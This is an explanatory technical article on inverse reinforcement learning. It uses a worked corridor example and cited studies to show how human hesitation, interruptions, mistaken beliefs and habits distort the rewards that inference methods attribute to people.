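# How hesitation, interruption and inefficiency in human behavior distort the values inferred from it

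## From recorded behavior to inferred values

Inferring values from behavior means working out what a person wants from a record of what they do. The record, which roboticists call a demonstration, is a sequence of situations and actions, such as a driver's steering and braking or the movements of a robot arm under someone's remote control. A program uses it to estimate what the person, called the demonstrator, was trying to achieve, so that a machine can pursue the same goal in situations the demonstrator never met. Steinhardt and Evans, two machine-learning researchers writing on the AI Alignment Forum, note that the computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed the approach as a way for AI systems to learn human values, and that almost any trace of human activity could serve as data. But an observer sees only actions, and has to assume some link between what people want and what they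 do to infer their values.

The link between people's values and their behavior is untidy. People hesitate, answer the phone, walk to the wrong shelf and do two things at once. If a program assumes a link that leaves no room for such behavior, it will attribute the behavior to preference and infer, for example, that a person who stopped liked stopping.

### Reward, value and advantage

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Suppose a person walks down a corridor to a door, taking one step a second. Positions are numbered by step, from 0 at the start to 10 at the door. The person may stop for a while at position 5.

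A state $s$ is the situation at one moment, here the person's position. An action $a$ is what the person does in that state, here stepping forward, stepping back or staying. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ describes how a person habitually behaves by giving the probability of each action in each state. The reward $r = R(s,a)$ measures how much the person wants a state and action, and $R$ is called the reward function. The return is the total reward over the whole walk, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards unless $\gamma = 1$.

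A person's values, in the everyday sense, correspond to the reward function. In reinforcement learning, however, the value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the expected return from $s$ onward if the person follows policy $\pi$. The action value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. The advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, measures how much better $a$ is than what the person does in $s$ on average.

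All of these depend on who acts afterwards. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory course, distinguishes $V^\pi$ from $V^*(s)$, the expected return for someone who acts as well as possible from $s$ onward. Suppose for now that every second before the door costs the walker one point, with no discounting. The best walker needs five more seconds from position 5, so $V^*(5) = -5$. Now suppose the actual walker stands still with probability one half each second, but only at position 5. That walker spends an average of two seconds there and four on the remaining steps, so $V^\pi(5) = -6$.

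The advantages also differ between the two policies. Stepping forward from position 5 has an action value of −5 under both, but its advantage is zero under the optimal policy and +1 under the walker's, only because the walker so often dawdles.

### Three routes from behavior to values

The point per second was made up, and in practice nobody gives the observer a reward function. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a technical overview of the field, represents each step of behavior as a state, an action, a reward and the next state. A human demonstration lacks the reward, and researchers handle the missing reward in three ways.

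Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward function that would explain the recorded actions. In the Bayesian version that Steinhardt and Evans describe, each candidate reward function starts with a prior probability, which is multiplied, for each recorded action, by the probability that a person with that reward function would have taken that action. The usual formula for that probability, Boltzmann rationality, makes an action exponentially more likely as its value rises.

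In a preference comparison, a person judges which of two stretches of behavior is better. A preference model, a formula for how likely a person is to prefer one stretch to another, converts many such judgments into scores.

Time-to-goal labels score each recorded moment by the time left until the task ended, or by the share of time already elapsed, so they need no reward function or judge. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) labels moment $t$ of a successful robot demonstration of length $T$ with $t/T$, so the thirtieth second of a one-minute recording scores 0.5.

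These routes lead to different kinds of value. A label that counts the time this demonstrator took, including pauses, reflects $V^\pi$. A correct reward function lets a machine compute $V^*$ and outperform the demonstrator. Confusing the two makes a person's slowness look like a property of the task. Behavior cloning, which trains a policy to copy the recorded actions, avoids this confusion because it infers no reward, but it also copies the pauses.

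### Why people stop and stray

People sometimes pause because they are deliberating. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a robotics study, starts from the observation that pauses and small movements in expert demonstrations often occur at critical states, where the task demands precision. Policies that the researchers trained on such data tended to idle in the same places. Such a pause is a sign of care, so an observer would be wrong to infer indifference from it.

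An interruption from outside is not evidence that a person values the task less. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) describes a researcher who receives a notification, checks email and then reads a set of paper reviews. The log shows that the researcher stopped whatever they were doing before the notification, but they may still want to finish it just as much.

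Hesitation and inefficiency sometimes come from the controls. Many robot demonstrations are recorded by teleoperation, with a person steering the robot from a distance. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *MoMaGen* that operators working in a simulator had trouble judging depth and often hesitated just before a grasp, with the gripper almost still. Van Haastregt, Orthmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hybrid Imitation Learning* that some motions are trivial for a robot but hard for a human operator to demonstrate, such as holding an exact orientation or turning a wrist joint through several full revolutions. Such limits can distort the inferred values because, as Steinhardt and Evans explain, an observer who wrongly assumes people have an ability may conclude that they place a high value on not using it.

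False beliefs lead people to act in ways that are efficient given what they believe but look pointless to an observer. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone travels to a café that has already closed. A program that assumes the person knew the opening hours infers that they wanted a walk. Forgetting has a similar effect. If someone keeps forgetting passwords and resetting them, a program that receives only key-presses could infer that resetting passwords is one of their goals.

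Recorded behavior also includes mistakes and attempts to correct them. Qin and colleagues list imprecise grasps, misaligned objects and unstable contact among the errors in robot demonstrations, followed by repeated attempts. An operator who overshoots has to back off before trying again, and so briefly moves away from what they want.

Finally, the person may be doing a second task. Shaikh and colleagues present a sequence of eight actions in which a computer user watches a cricket match, turns to a dashboard of machine-learning experiments, then goes back to the match and again to the dashboard. An observer who assumes a single goal has to treat either the match or the work as a detour. Unlike a phone call, the second task is the person's own choice, so it is evidence of what the person wants.

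Several of these causes can explain the same act. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who takes a drug widely known not to work. The person may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences. A stop at position 5 of the corridor is just as ambiguous.

| Cause | What happens at position 5 | What follows about the walker's wants |
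|---|---|---|
| Deliberation | The walker checks a note to make sure this is the right door | Choosing the right door matters more than a few seconds |
| Outside interruption | The phone rings | The door may matter as much as before |
| Poor control of an interface | The "walker" is a robot, and its operator cannot judge the distance ahead | Nothing about standing still; the operator would have gone on if able |
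| False belief | The walker wrongly thinks the door is locked for another minute | The walker wants to go through, enough to wait |
| Correction of a mistake | The walker has dropped the key and picks it up | The walker wants to go through and needs the key |
| Second task | The walker writes a message to a friend | Both the door and the message matter |

Another explanation, and the one a naive program would choose, is that the walker likes being at position 5, perhaps for the view from a window. A list of positions isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. Strictly speaking, a state describes the situation completely, and OpenAI calls a description that leaves things out an "observation". "Position 5" is an observation in this sense because it leaves out the phone, the key and everything the walker believes about the door.

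### What a recorder keeps

Whether a pause enters the calculation depends on how the behavior is recorded. A fixed-interval log takes readings at regular times, as a video camera does. If the walker stands at position 5 for five seconds, a log with one reading per second contains sixteen readings, six of them at position 5, and fifteen actions, five of which are "stay". An event log adds an entry only when something happens, so it contains the same ten forward steps as it would if the walker had never stopped. This makes a large difference in Bayesian IRL, where the fixed-interval log contributes five extra factors, as though the walker had made a new decision every second to stand still, and the event log contributes none.

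Records of computer use are often event logs. Steinhardt and Evans consider website data promising for IRL because a site can store both the page a person saw and each click or scroll, but a minute spent reading without touching the mouse adds no action to the log. The recorder in *Work2Skill* (2026), a system that derives reusable skills for AI agents from people's computer work, saves screen images mainly around clicks, keyboard shortcuts and changes of window. Shaikh and colleagues likewise store screenshots only around a user's input. In a test on three ten-minute sessions, this cut the stored video from 295 to 76 megabytes, and the automatic descriptions of what the user did matched human-written ones about as well as before (0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.57). This is good evidence that the method preserves actions but weak evidence about pauses, because the human-written descriptions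 were lists of actions.

Timestamps can record how long a pause lasted but not what happened during it, so software that uses them needs a rule for interpreting the pause. *Activity Frames* (2026), which compiles screen activity into a memory for AI agents, counts a gap between two snapshots as active time only if it lasts 300 seconds or less, and counts at most 90 seconds of it. A one-minute pause counts in full, a four-minute pause counts as a minute and a half, and a six-minute pause adds nothing. In *AppAgent-Claw*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a recorder of mouse and keyboard events that adds an explicit "wait" step whenever more than 0.8 seconds pass between events. The software repeats that wait when it replays the task, whether the original user was watching a page load or looking out of the window.

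Steps in a fixed-interval log may not represent equal amounts of time either, since researchers often clean the log before training. Li and colleagues cut out stretches of five time steps over which every joint position changed by less than 0.001. *SCAP* (2026), another robotics paper, uses a stricter rule that deletes near-stationary frames however briefly the robot stood still. The original timestamps survive, but a block of 32 successive movement targets no longer covers a fixed amount of real time. After such cleaning, the number of steps no longer reflects how many seconds a task took.

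Some gaps in a log occur because recording was switched off, rather than because of the task or the person's pace. In April 2026 Meta introduced a tool that recorded its US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, with occasional screenshots, to train its AI models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), the company let staff switch the tracking off for up to 30 minutes during sensitive tasks, before it suspended the program. A half-hour gap in such a log could be a lunch break or work on immigration papers. The recorder in *Work2Skill* saves an image whenever recording pauses or resumes, which at least makes it possible to tell whether the person was idle or the recording was paused.

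Suppose a fixed-interval log of the corridor walk records only the walker's position, once a second. The walker covers the ten steps, stopping at position 5 for $k$ seconds, where $k = 0$ means no stop. The observer does not know the walker's reward function or the reason for the stop, and has to estimate how much the walker wants to reach the door.

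## How an assumption of rationality turns a pause or detour into a preference

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, name the three most common assumptions about how preferences produce behavior: strict optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximal causal entropy, a refinement of the maximum-entropy method described below. Under each, the seconds the walker spends at position 5 are evidence about what the walker wants. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the walker can only step forward or stay, loses $c$ points for every second before reaching the door, and does not discount future points unless stated.

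### Strict optimality

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which introduced IRL, took as its data "observed, optimal behavior". A person who behaves optimally always takes an action with the highest action value. If $c$ is positive, staying never has the highest value, because it reduces the walker's reward by $c$ and leaves the walker in the same place. So a single second of standing still has probability zero under every reward function that penalizes waiting. Bayesian IRL multiplies the probabilities of the observed actions, so the posterior probability of those reward functions stays at zero even after a thousand brisk walks.

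In the log, the walker both stays at position 5 and leaves it, so a reward function that makes this behavior optimal must make both actions exactly equally good. The reward for a second spent there must therefore be zero, or positive if future rewards are discounted, to make up for the delay. If the best walker could expect 10 points from there on and $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward has to be 0.1 points a second. The conclusion is the same whether the walker stops for one second or forty. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward function that is zero everywhere also fits, because it makes every walk optimal.

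Economists faced the same problem. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey IRL alongside its older counterpart in economics and note that a decision problem usually has only one best action in each state. An optimal walker would therefore leave position 5 at once every time, or stay there forever. Economists deal with this by assuming that the person knows something the observer doesn't. They add a private shock $\varepsilon(a)$ to each action's value, and the person picks the action with the largest $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$. A ringing phone could be such a shock. The person still chooses optimally, but the choices look partly random to the observer.

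### Boltzmann rationality

If the shocks follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, and the person receives a fresh, independent set at every step, the choices follow the Boltzmann formula:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

The parameter $\beta$ is larger when the shocks are smaller. As Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, explain, a very large $\beta$ describes a nearly perfect decision-maker, and $\beta = 0$ describes someone who acts at random. Versions of the formula differ in which action value they use. With $Q^*$, the value of taking an action and then behaving optimally, the corridor is easy to work out. Staying for a second postpones everything by a second and changes nothing else, so its action value is lower than that of moving by exactly $c$. Dividing the probability of moving by the probability of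 staying and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln \frac{\pi(\text{move})}{\pi(\text{stay})} = \beta c$$

The log contains ten moves and $k$ waits. If $p$ is the probability of moving, the probability of the whole log is $p^{10}(1-p)^k$, which is largest when $p = 10/(10+k)$. The best estimate of $\beta c$ is therefore $\ln(10/k)$.

| Length of the stop | Estimate of $\beta c$, one waiting cost for the whole corridor | Log odds of leaving against staying, position 5 alone |
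|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.30 | 0 |
| 8 seconds | 0.22 | −2.08 |
| 40 seconds | 0 (−1.39 without the floor) | −3.69 |

With a one-second stop, moving comes out ten times as likely as waiting, and the walker seems to be in a hurry. An eight-second stop brings the estimate close to zero. At ten seconds it reaches zero, and if the observer rules out negative costs, it stays there for every longer stop. The inferred walker is then indifferent to delay, although the real one walked every step of the corridor as fast as the log can show. (Without any stop the estimate has no upper limit, and only the observer's prior keeps it finite.)

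A program that can assign rewards to particular places can also fit the log by making position 5 attractive while still penalizing time heavily in the rest of the corridor. The log contains one departure from position 5 and $k$ waits there, so the log odds of leaving are $-\ln k$. When $k$ exceeds 1, the best-fitting action value of staying is higher than that of leaving. This error is much worse than underestimating the walker's hurry, because a machine that computed the best behavior from such a reward function would walk to position 5 and stay there forever, whereas the walker left after eight seconds. (Some discounting is necessary here, or the value of staying forever would be infinite.)

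More data corrects this slowly. Suppose the observer logs many walks, and only one includes a stop. Leaving position 5 becomes the better action again only once the number of walks exceeds the number of seconds in the stop. That takes nine walks for an eight-second stop and 301 for a five-minute phone call.

The estimate also depends on how often the recorder takes a reading. With two readings a second, the eight-second stop would be recorded as 16 waits and the walking as 20 half-steps. The best estimate would still be 0.22, but it would now be the penalty for waiting half a second, so the inferred penalty for a full second would double even though the walk was the same.

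### Careless, or in no hurry

The formula contains $\beta$ and $c$ only as a product. Suppose one walker acts with precision ($\beta = 2.2$) but hardly minds waiting ($c = 0.1$), while another minds a great deal ($c = 2.2$) but acts almost at random ($\beta = 0.1$). For both, $\beta c = 0.22$, so they produce the same walks with the same probabilities, and an observer cannot tell them apart from corridor logs, however many there are. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help, because the walker who minds waiting would be grateful for a faster route and the other would barely notice it.

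The ambiguity is harmless if the observer only needs to rank possible behaviors, because a wrong $\beta$ rescales every inferred reward by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. A wrong $\beta$ is the only error for which Skalse and Abate could prove that the Boltzmann assumption always preserves the full ranking. If the walker makes other choices with the same $\beta$, such as whether to pay for a shortcut, the observer can also work out how much money a second is worth to the walker. But this works only if the walker is equally careful about walking and paying, which the observer can't check from the corridor log.

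Even a perfect fit to the data would not show that the inferred rewards are right. In an example from Rawat and Rust, the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often a person performs it, $\hat{r}(s,a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s)$. In the version of the model that they derive from private shocks, this reward function always reproduces the person's behavior exactly. For a walker who stays at position 5 in eight seconds out of nine, it gives −0.12 for staying there, −2.20 for leaving, and 0 for every step elsewhere. These values only redescribe the walker's habits as preferences. Rawat and Rust warn that predictions from such estimates can fail when the environment changes.

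### Maximum entropy and whatever is nearby

Ziebart and colleagues apply the exponential rule to whole paths instead of single actions. They describe each path $\zeta$ by a list of feature counts $f_\zeta$, such as the number of seconds spent near a window, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these counts, $\theta^\top f_\zeta$. Many probability distributions over paths would reproduce the demonstrator's average counts. They choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is otherwise as random as possible, because it adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the counts. For a setting without chance events, that distribution is

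$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\zeta'} e^{\theta^\top f_{\zeta'}}$$

To find the weights, the program maximizes the log-probability of the demonstrated path, $\theta^\top f_\zeta - \ln Z(\theta)$. The derivative of the first term is the demonstrated count $f_\zeta$. The derivative of $\ln Z$ is $\sum_{\zeta'} f_{\zeta'} e^{\theta^\top f_{\zeta'}} / Z(\theta)$, an average of the counts of all paths weighted by their probability, or in other words the expected count. The direction in which to change the weights is therefore

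$$\nabla_\theta \ln P(\zeta \mid \theta) = f_\zeta - \mathbb{E}_\theta[f]$$

A feature's weight goes up if the demonstrator's count for it is higher than the current weights predict, and down if the count is lower. With several demonstrations, the average of their counts replaces $f_\zeta$. Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this rule is appealing because, if the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, a machine that matches the demonstrator's expected counts also earns the same expected reward as the demonstrator, even if the inferred weights are wrong.

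A pause adds to the count of everything around it. Suppose that positions 4, 5 and 6 are near a window. A nonstop walk contains three readings near the window, and a walk with an eight-second stop there contains eleven. Suppose also that earlier data have fixed the penalty for each second at 2.30 (with $\beta$ absorbed into the units) and that the window's weight starts at zero. Each extra second of waiting then makes a path one-tenth as probable, so the model predicts 1.11 readings at each position and 3.33 near the window. The demonstration with the stop has $11 - 3.33 = 7.67$ more readings near the window than predicted, so the weight rises until the two counts match. They match when a second near the window is worth 1.98 points, which nearly cancels the penalty for the delay. A forty-second stop would raise the weight to 2.23. Longer stops bring the weight closer to 2.30, but it never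 reaches that value, because waiting would then carry no penalty and the sum $Z$ over ever-longer paths would be infinite.

The calculation used only the window's location. A fire extinguisher on the wall beside the same three positions would have identical counts, and a program that starts both weights at zero and updates them equally would give each a weight of 0.99. The walker was on the phone, but the program would infer a mild preference for being near both the window and the fire extinguisher. Because the fitted model matches the counts, a machine that samples its walks from it will, on average, linger near the window for as long as the person did.

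The first large application of the method avoided this problem through data preparation. Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They split the traces into about 13,000 trips wherever a driver stopped for longer than a set time, and discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. Their features were miles of each type of road and numbers of turns, so idling halfway along a street added nothing to any count. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77.3% for a Boltzmann model of single turns. This is good evidence about route preferences, but before fitting the model, the researchers had removed many of the stops and loops that would have distorted the weights.

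### Detours and duplicate routes

A detour raises a different problem, because its probability depends on how many other routes the program includes. Suppose the walker can go straight down the corridor or through a side hall, and likes both routes equally. The exponential rule gives each a probability of 1/2. Now suppose the side hall has three doorways a few feet apart, which makes three nearly identical detours. With four equally good paths, the probability of going straight falls to 1/4. The walker's tastes have not changed, and it's hard to believe that two extra doorways would halve anyone's chance of going straight.

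Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace the problem to the formula's origin in a rule that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed for choices among distinct options. Critics noticed as early as 1960 that adding a copy of one option distorts the rule's predictions. Robots and walkers choose among paths that vary continuously, so almost every path has near-copies.

As a result, the program learns too much from routes with few neighbors and too little from routes with many. Suppose it compares the hypothesis that the walker is indifferent with the hypothesis that the walker prefers the straight route strongly enough to triple its weight. If one detour is available, a straight walk has probability 3/4 under the preference and 1/2 under indifference, so it favors the preference by 1.5 to 1. With three detours, the probabilities are 1/2 and 1/4, and the same walk favors the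 preference by 2 to 1. If the walker takes a detour instead, the evidence for an equally strong preference for detours is 1.5 to 1 when one detour is available but only 1.2 to 1 when there are three.

The correction that Bobu and colleagues propose, called LESS, divides the weight of each path by the amount of similar company it has:

$$p(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{R(\phi(\xi))}}{\int s(\phi(\xi), \bar{\xi})\, d\bar{\xi}}$$

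Here $\phi(\xi)$ is the list of features of path $\xi$, and $s$ measures how similar the features of another path $\bar{\xi}$ are. The similarity is highest when the features are identical and falls off along a bell curve as they diverge. In the example, the straight route shares its features with no other route, so it keeps a weight of 1. Each of the three detours shares its features with the other two, so its weight drops to 1/3. The probability of going straight returns to 1/2, and each detour has a probability of 1/6.

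The researchers tested the idea on 80 people recruited online and excluded three who failed an attention check. Participants saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and chose a route around it. In one group, the grid offered a single good route on the left and a mirror-image route on the right, and 47.5% chose the left. Another group saw the same grid with two more equally short routes on the right. The Boltzmann rule predicts from the first group's choices that the share choosing left would fall to 23%, while LESS predicts no change. The actual share was 41%.

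The result was clearly closer to the LESS prediction, and its difference from the Boltzmann prediction was statistically significant. But only 37 people saw the larger set of routes, too few to rule out a modest effect of the extra options. They also chose among drawings of routes, which is very different from walking down a corridor while distracted. In simulations, each rule inferred the true reward more accurately than the other when the simulated people followed it, so LESS helps only to the extent that people group similar routes together.

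Ziebart and colleagues describe a journey with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. A Boltzmann model that treats each turn as a separate choice gives the separate route a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/4. It gives different probabilities for the return journey, where the forks come in a different order. Ziebart and colleagues considered this a defect and preferred a model of choice among whole routes, which gives each route 1/3 in both directions. LESS, a later model, makes similar routes share probability. By its reasoning, 1/2 for the separate route may be right if the other two are nearly identical, but the reason should be their similarity rather than where the road forks.

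Pauses also create many near-copies of the same path. A walker who waits for eight seconds in total can spread them over the ten positions before the door in 24,310 ways, but can walk without waiting in only one. A path-based model with no penalty for time therefore makes an eight-second delay 24,310 times as probable as no delay. Under such a model, people dawdle by default, and a prompt walk looks like a strong sign of hurry. LESS would treat all 24,310 paths as a single option if total time were the only feature. But it changes only how much a path counts as evidence, so it still could not tell whether the walker paused to take a phone call or because they liked the window.

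### Treating the stop as noise

Defenders of the Boltzmann rule can reply that it was designed for imperfect behavior. It gives every action some probability, so with a low enough $\beta$, pauses and detours should count as noise and not change the inferred preferences.

This is right for rare, independent slips. Suppose that over 100 walks the walker hesitates 20 times, for one second each, and the hesitations are spread evenly along the corridor. The log has 1,000 moves and 20 waits, so the estimate of $\beta c$ is $\ln 50$, or 3.91. Each position has 100 departures and two waits, so none of them looks attractive. The walker correctly appears slightly less decisive than a perfect one.

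A long stop is different because its seconds are not independent, although a fixed-interval log records them as separate decisions. Compare a hurried walker, with $\beta c = 2.30$, to an unhurried one, with $\beta c = 0.22$. The ten moves and eight waits are about 2,400 times as probable for the unhurried walker, but nearly all of that apparent evidence comes from counting one phone call eight times. Rawat and Rust call the assumption that shocks are independent from one step to the next restrictive, and say economists make it for computational reasons. They describe the methods that allow a shock to persist as burdensome.

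Lowering $\beta$ also changes what the model predicts about the walker's other choices, because the same $\beta$ applies to all of them. Suppose there are two doors at the end of the corridor, and choosing the wrong one is as bad for the walker as waiting five seconds. At $\beta c = 2.30$, the model predicts that the walker will almost never choose the wrong door. If the program instead explains the eight-second stop by lowering $\beta$ until $\beta c = 0.22$, the model predicts that the walker will choose the wrong door about one time in four, even though the log contains no evidence that the walker is confused about doors.

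One possible repair is to let $\beta$ vary. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, makes it a function of the state, so a program could treat the walker as careless at position 5 and careful everywhere else. This limits the distortion, but it can't explain a long stop. Even at $\beta = 0$ the walker leaves with probability one half each second, so an eight-second stop followed by a departure has a probability of one in 512. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) instead fits a separate rationality value to each of two batches of demonstrations, one gathered without guidance and the other after directing people's attention to features that the first batch had left unclear. That is reasonable when the researchers created the difference themselves, but an observer who finds a gap in a log usually doesn't know of any such difference.

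Noise is also the wrong way to describe a mistaken belief. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every action, since the randomness enters only when the person chooses. A walker who wrongly thinks the door will stay locked for another minute has those values wrong, and will wait just as deliberately tomorrow if the belief persists. In simulations, Chan and colleagues found that treating such systematic errors as noise can be worse than learning nothing from the behavior.

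A habit can also be mistaken for a preference. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a commuter with three routes to work who takes route A four days in a row, although route B is better. If the program already knows the commuter's reward function, the Boltzmann rule still confidently predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's deviation as an independent error. If the program is inferring the reward function, it counts those four days as evidence that the commuter prefers A.

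"The Boltzmann Policy Distribution" tests the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its expected return, on recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchen layouts, the model predicted the players' next actions no better than random guessing, even though it had the true reward function. The paper's alternative applies the exponential rule to whole policies, $p(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}$, where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$. Under this rule, a player who has gone the long way round a counter once is likely to do so again. By adapting to each player within a session of under three minutes, the alternative predicted actions nearly as well as behavior cloning trained on recordings of other players.

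This is strong evidence that human inefficiency is not mostly independent noise, but weaker evidence about inferred values, because the researchers supplied the reward function and measured only prediction. Their illustration of players repeating the same inefficient action also leaves out "stay" actions, which matter most in the corridor. A distribution over policies helps with behavior that repeats. Such a model could learn a walker's habit of stopping at position 5 to check a note, but it could not learn a pattern from a phone that rings once.

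## How large the error becomes when the assumption is wrong

Chan and colleagues simulated people, choosing both their rewards and their flaws, and measured how well a learning program recovered the rewards. They used simulations because nobody can look up a real person's true reward function and compare it with an inferred one. Asking people what they want does not solve this problem, because an experimenter would have to make assumptions about the flaws in their answers too.

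### Simulated people with chosen flaws

They started from the Bellman equation, which gives the value of a state for someone who acts optimally:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

An action $a$ can lead to several next states $s'$, with probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$. The sum averages the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and the maximum picks the action with the highest average. Changing one part of the equation models a person with one kind of flaw, and a parameter sets the strength of that flaw.

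| Part changed | New rule | Resulting person |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | An average that favors better actions replaces the maximum | Boltzmann-rational |
| Probabilities | Likely outcomes seem more certain than they are | Overestimates their own control |
| Probabilities | Good outcomes seem more likely, or less likely, than they are | Optimist or pessimist |
| Reward | Large amounts count for less than their size, and losses can count for more than gains | Loss-averse |
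| Adding up rewards | The best single moment replaces the total | Cares only about peaks |
| Discounting | The person discounts too steeply, or looks only $h$ steps ahead | Short-sighted |

The main tests used 20 random decision problems, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action led to one of two randomly chosen states. Leaving any of three particular states gave a reward, and each of the three rewards could take four values, which makes $4^3 = 64$ candidate reward functions. The learner observed 3, 15 or 30 steps of behavior and updated its beliefs about the candidates by exact Bayesian calculation, so approximation errors could not affect the results.

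The measure was log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner finally assigns to the true reward function. A learner that assigns equal probability to 64 candidate reward functions has a log loss of $\ln 64 = 4.16$. The loss is zero if the learner is certain of the true reward function, and it can be far above 4.16 if the learner is confident in a wrong one.

In the corridor example, the learner can end up with a less accurate belief than if it had ignored the walk. Suppose the walker is in a hurry ($\beta c = 2.30$), and the learner at first gives even odds to that and to an unhurried walker ($\beta c = 0.22$). Its log loss is $\ln 2 = 0.69$. An eight-second phone call makes the recorded walk about 2,400 times as probable for the unhurried walker as for the hurried one, so the probability the learner assigns to the truth falls to about 1 in 2,400 and its log loss rises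 to 7.8.

Chan and colleagues found the same kind of harm when they compared a learner that knew each simulated person's flaw with one that always assumed Boltzmann rationality at $\beta = 10$. They plot this comparison without stating the values, but report that the wrong assumption did much more damage than the differences between flaws. It could even leave the learner worse off than if it had kept its prior. The wrong assumption also did great harm in a driving simulation.

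One example is a small grid with a modest reward nearby and another farther away. A person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to the nearby reward because the other is beyond that range. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality treats this as a considered choice between the two, and infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more.

The learner could avoid most of the error without a perfect model of the person. In many cases it only needed to know the kind of flaw, even if it had the strength wrong. A learner that mistook a four-step horizon for steep discounting, for example, also did significantly better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. This is encouraging for anyone who can identify the flaw, but all the flaws tested change how a person pursues a reward. The tests did not include interruptions such as a ringing phone.

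### What a known flaw can reveal

When the learner had the correct model, flawed people were often more informative than rational ones. With 30 steps of behavior, the learner recovered the reward better from a flawed person than from a rational one for at least one strength of every flaw except loss aversion. Optimism helped most. At other strengths, the same flaws made inference worse.

The explanation uses mutual information, which measures how much seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

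$$I(\theta; d(\theta)) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid d(\theta))$$

Here $\theta$ is the reward function, $d(\theta)$ is the policy of a person who has it, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If people with different rewards all behave alike, the mutual information is zero. A perfectly rational walker never waits, whether the penalty per second is 0.1 points or 2.2, so the walk gives no information about the penalty. A Boltzmann-rational walker with $\beta = 1$ waits 48% of the time at the lower penalty and 10% at the higher, so a learner can tell which penalty applies from a long enough record. Chan and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a choice between two actions. Inferring the reward this way requires knowing $\beta$.

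In their driving test, a driver wants to move into a lane where two slower cars are traveling. The researchers gave the driver one of four weights on keeping up speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars whatever the weight. A short-sighted driver, who plans only three or five steps ahead, swings off the road to overtake if the weight on speed is high enough and merges otherwise. An observer can therefore learn more about how much the driver values speed from the short-sighted driver's choice, even though the overtaking is bad driving.

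| Planning horizon | Information gained about the reward | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.696 | 0.690 |
| 5 steps | 0.562 | 0.824 |
| 7 steps | 0.004 | 1.383 |

The learner could gain at most $\ln 4 = 1.39$ about four equally likely weights. It gains 0.562 if the driver's behavior separates one weight from the other three, and 0.69 if the behavior splits the weights into two pairs. In all of these tests, the learner knew the driver's horizon exactly, but someone watching a real driver would not.

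A flaw in behavior is informative only if its effects vary with what the person wants. An outside interruption, such as a phone call, is just as likely for a walker who badly wants to reach the door as for one who hardly cares. Modeling the call correctly keeps the learner from drawing a false conclusion, but adds nothing to what it can infer from the rest of the walk.

### When a slightly wrong model is good enough

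No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small mismatch causes a small error. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the person's actual choices and the choices the model expects:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi) = \sum_a \pi^*(a \mid s)\,\ln \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a \mid s)}$$

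Suppose the model predicts that a walker will wait 5% of the time, but the walker actually waits 30% of the time. The divergence is $0.3 \ln(0.30/0.05) + 0.7 \ln(0.70/0.95) = 0.32$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Over ten observed seconds the total is 3.2 nats, so a typical record is about 25 times as probable under the walker's actual waiting rate as under the model.

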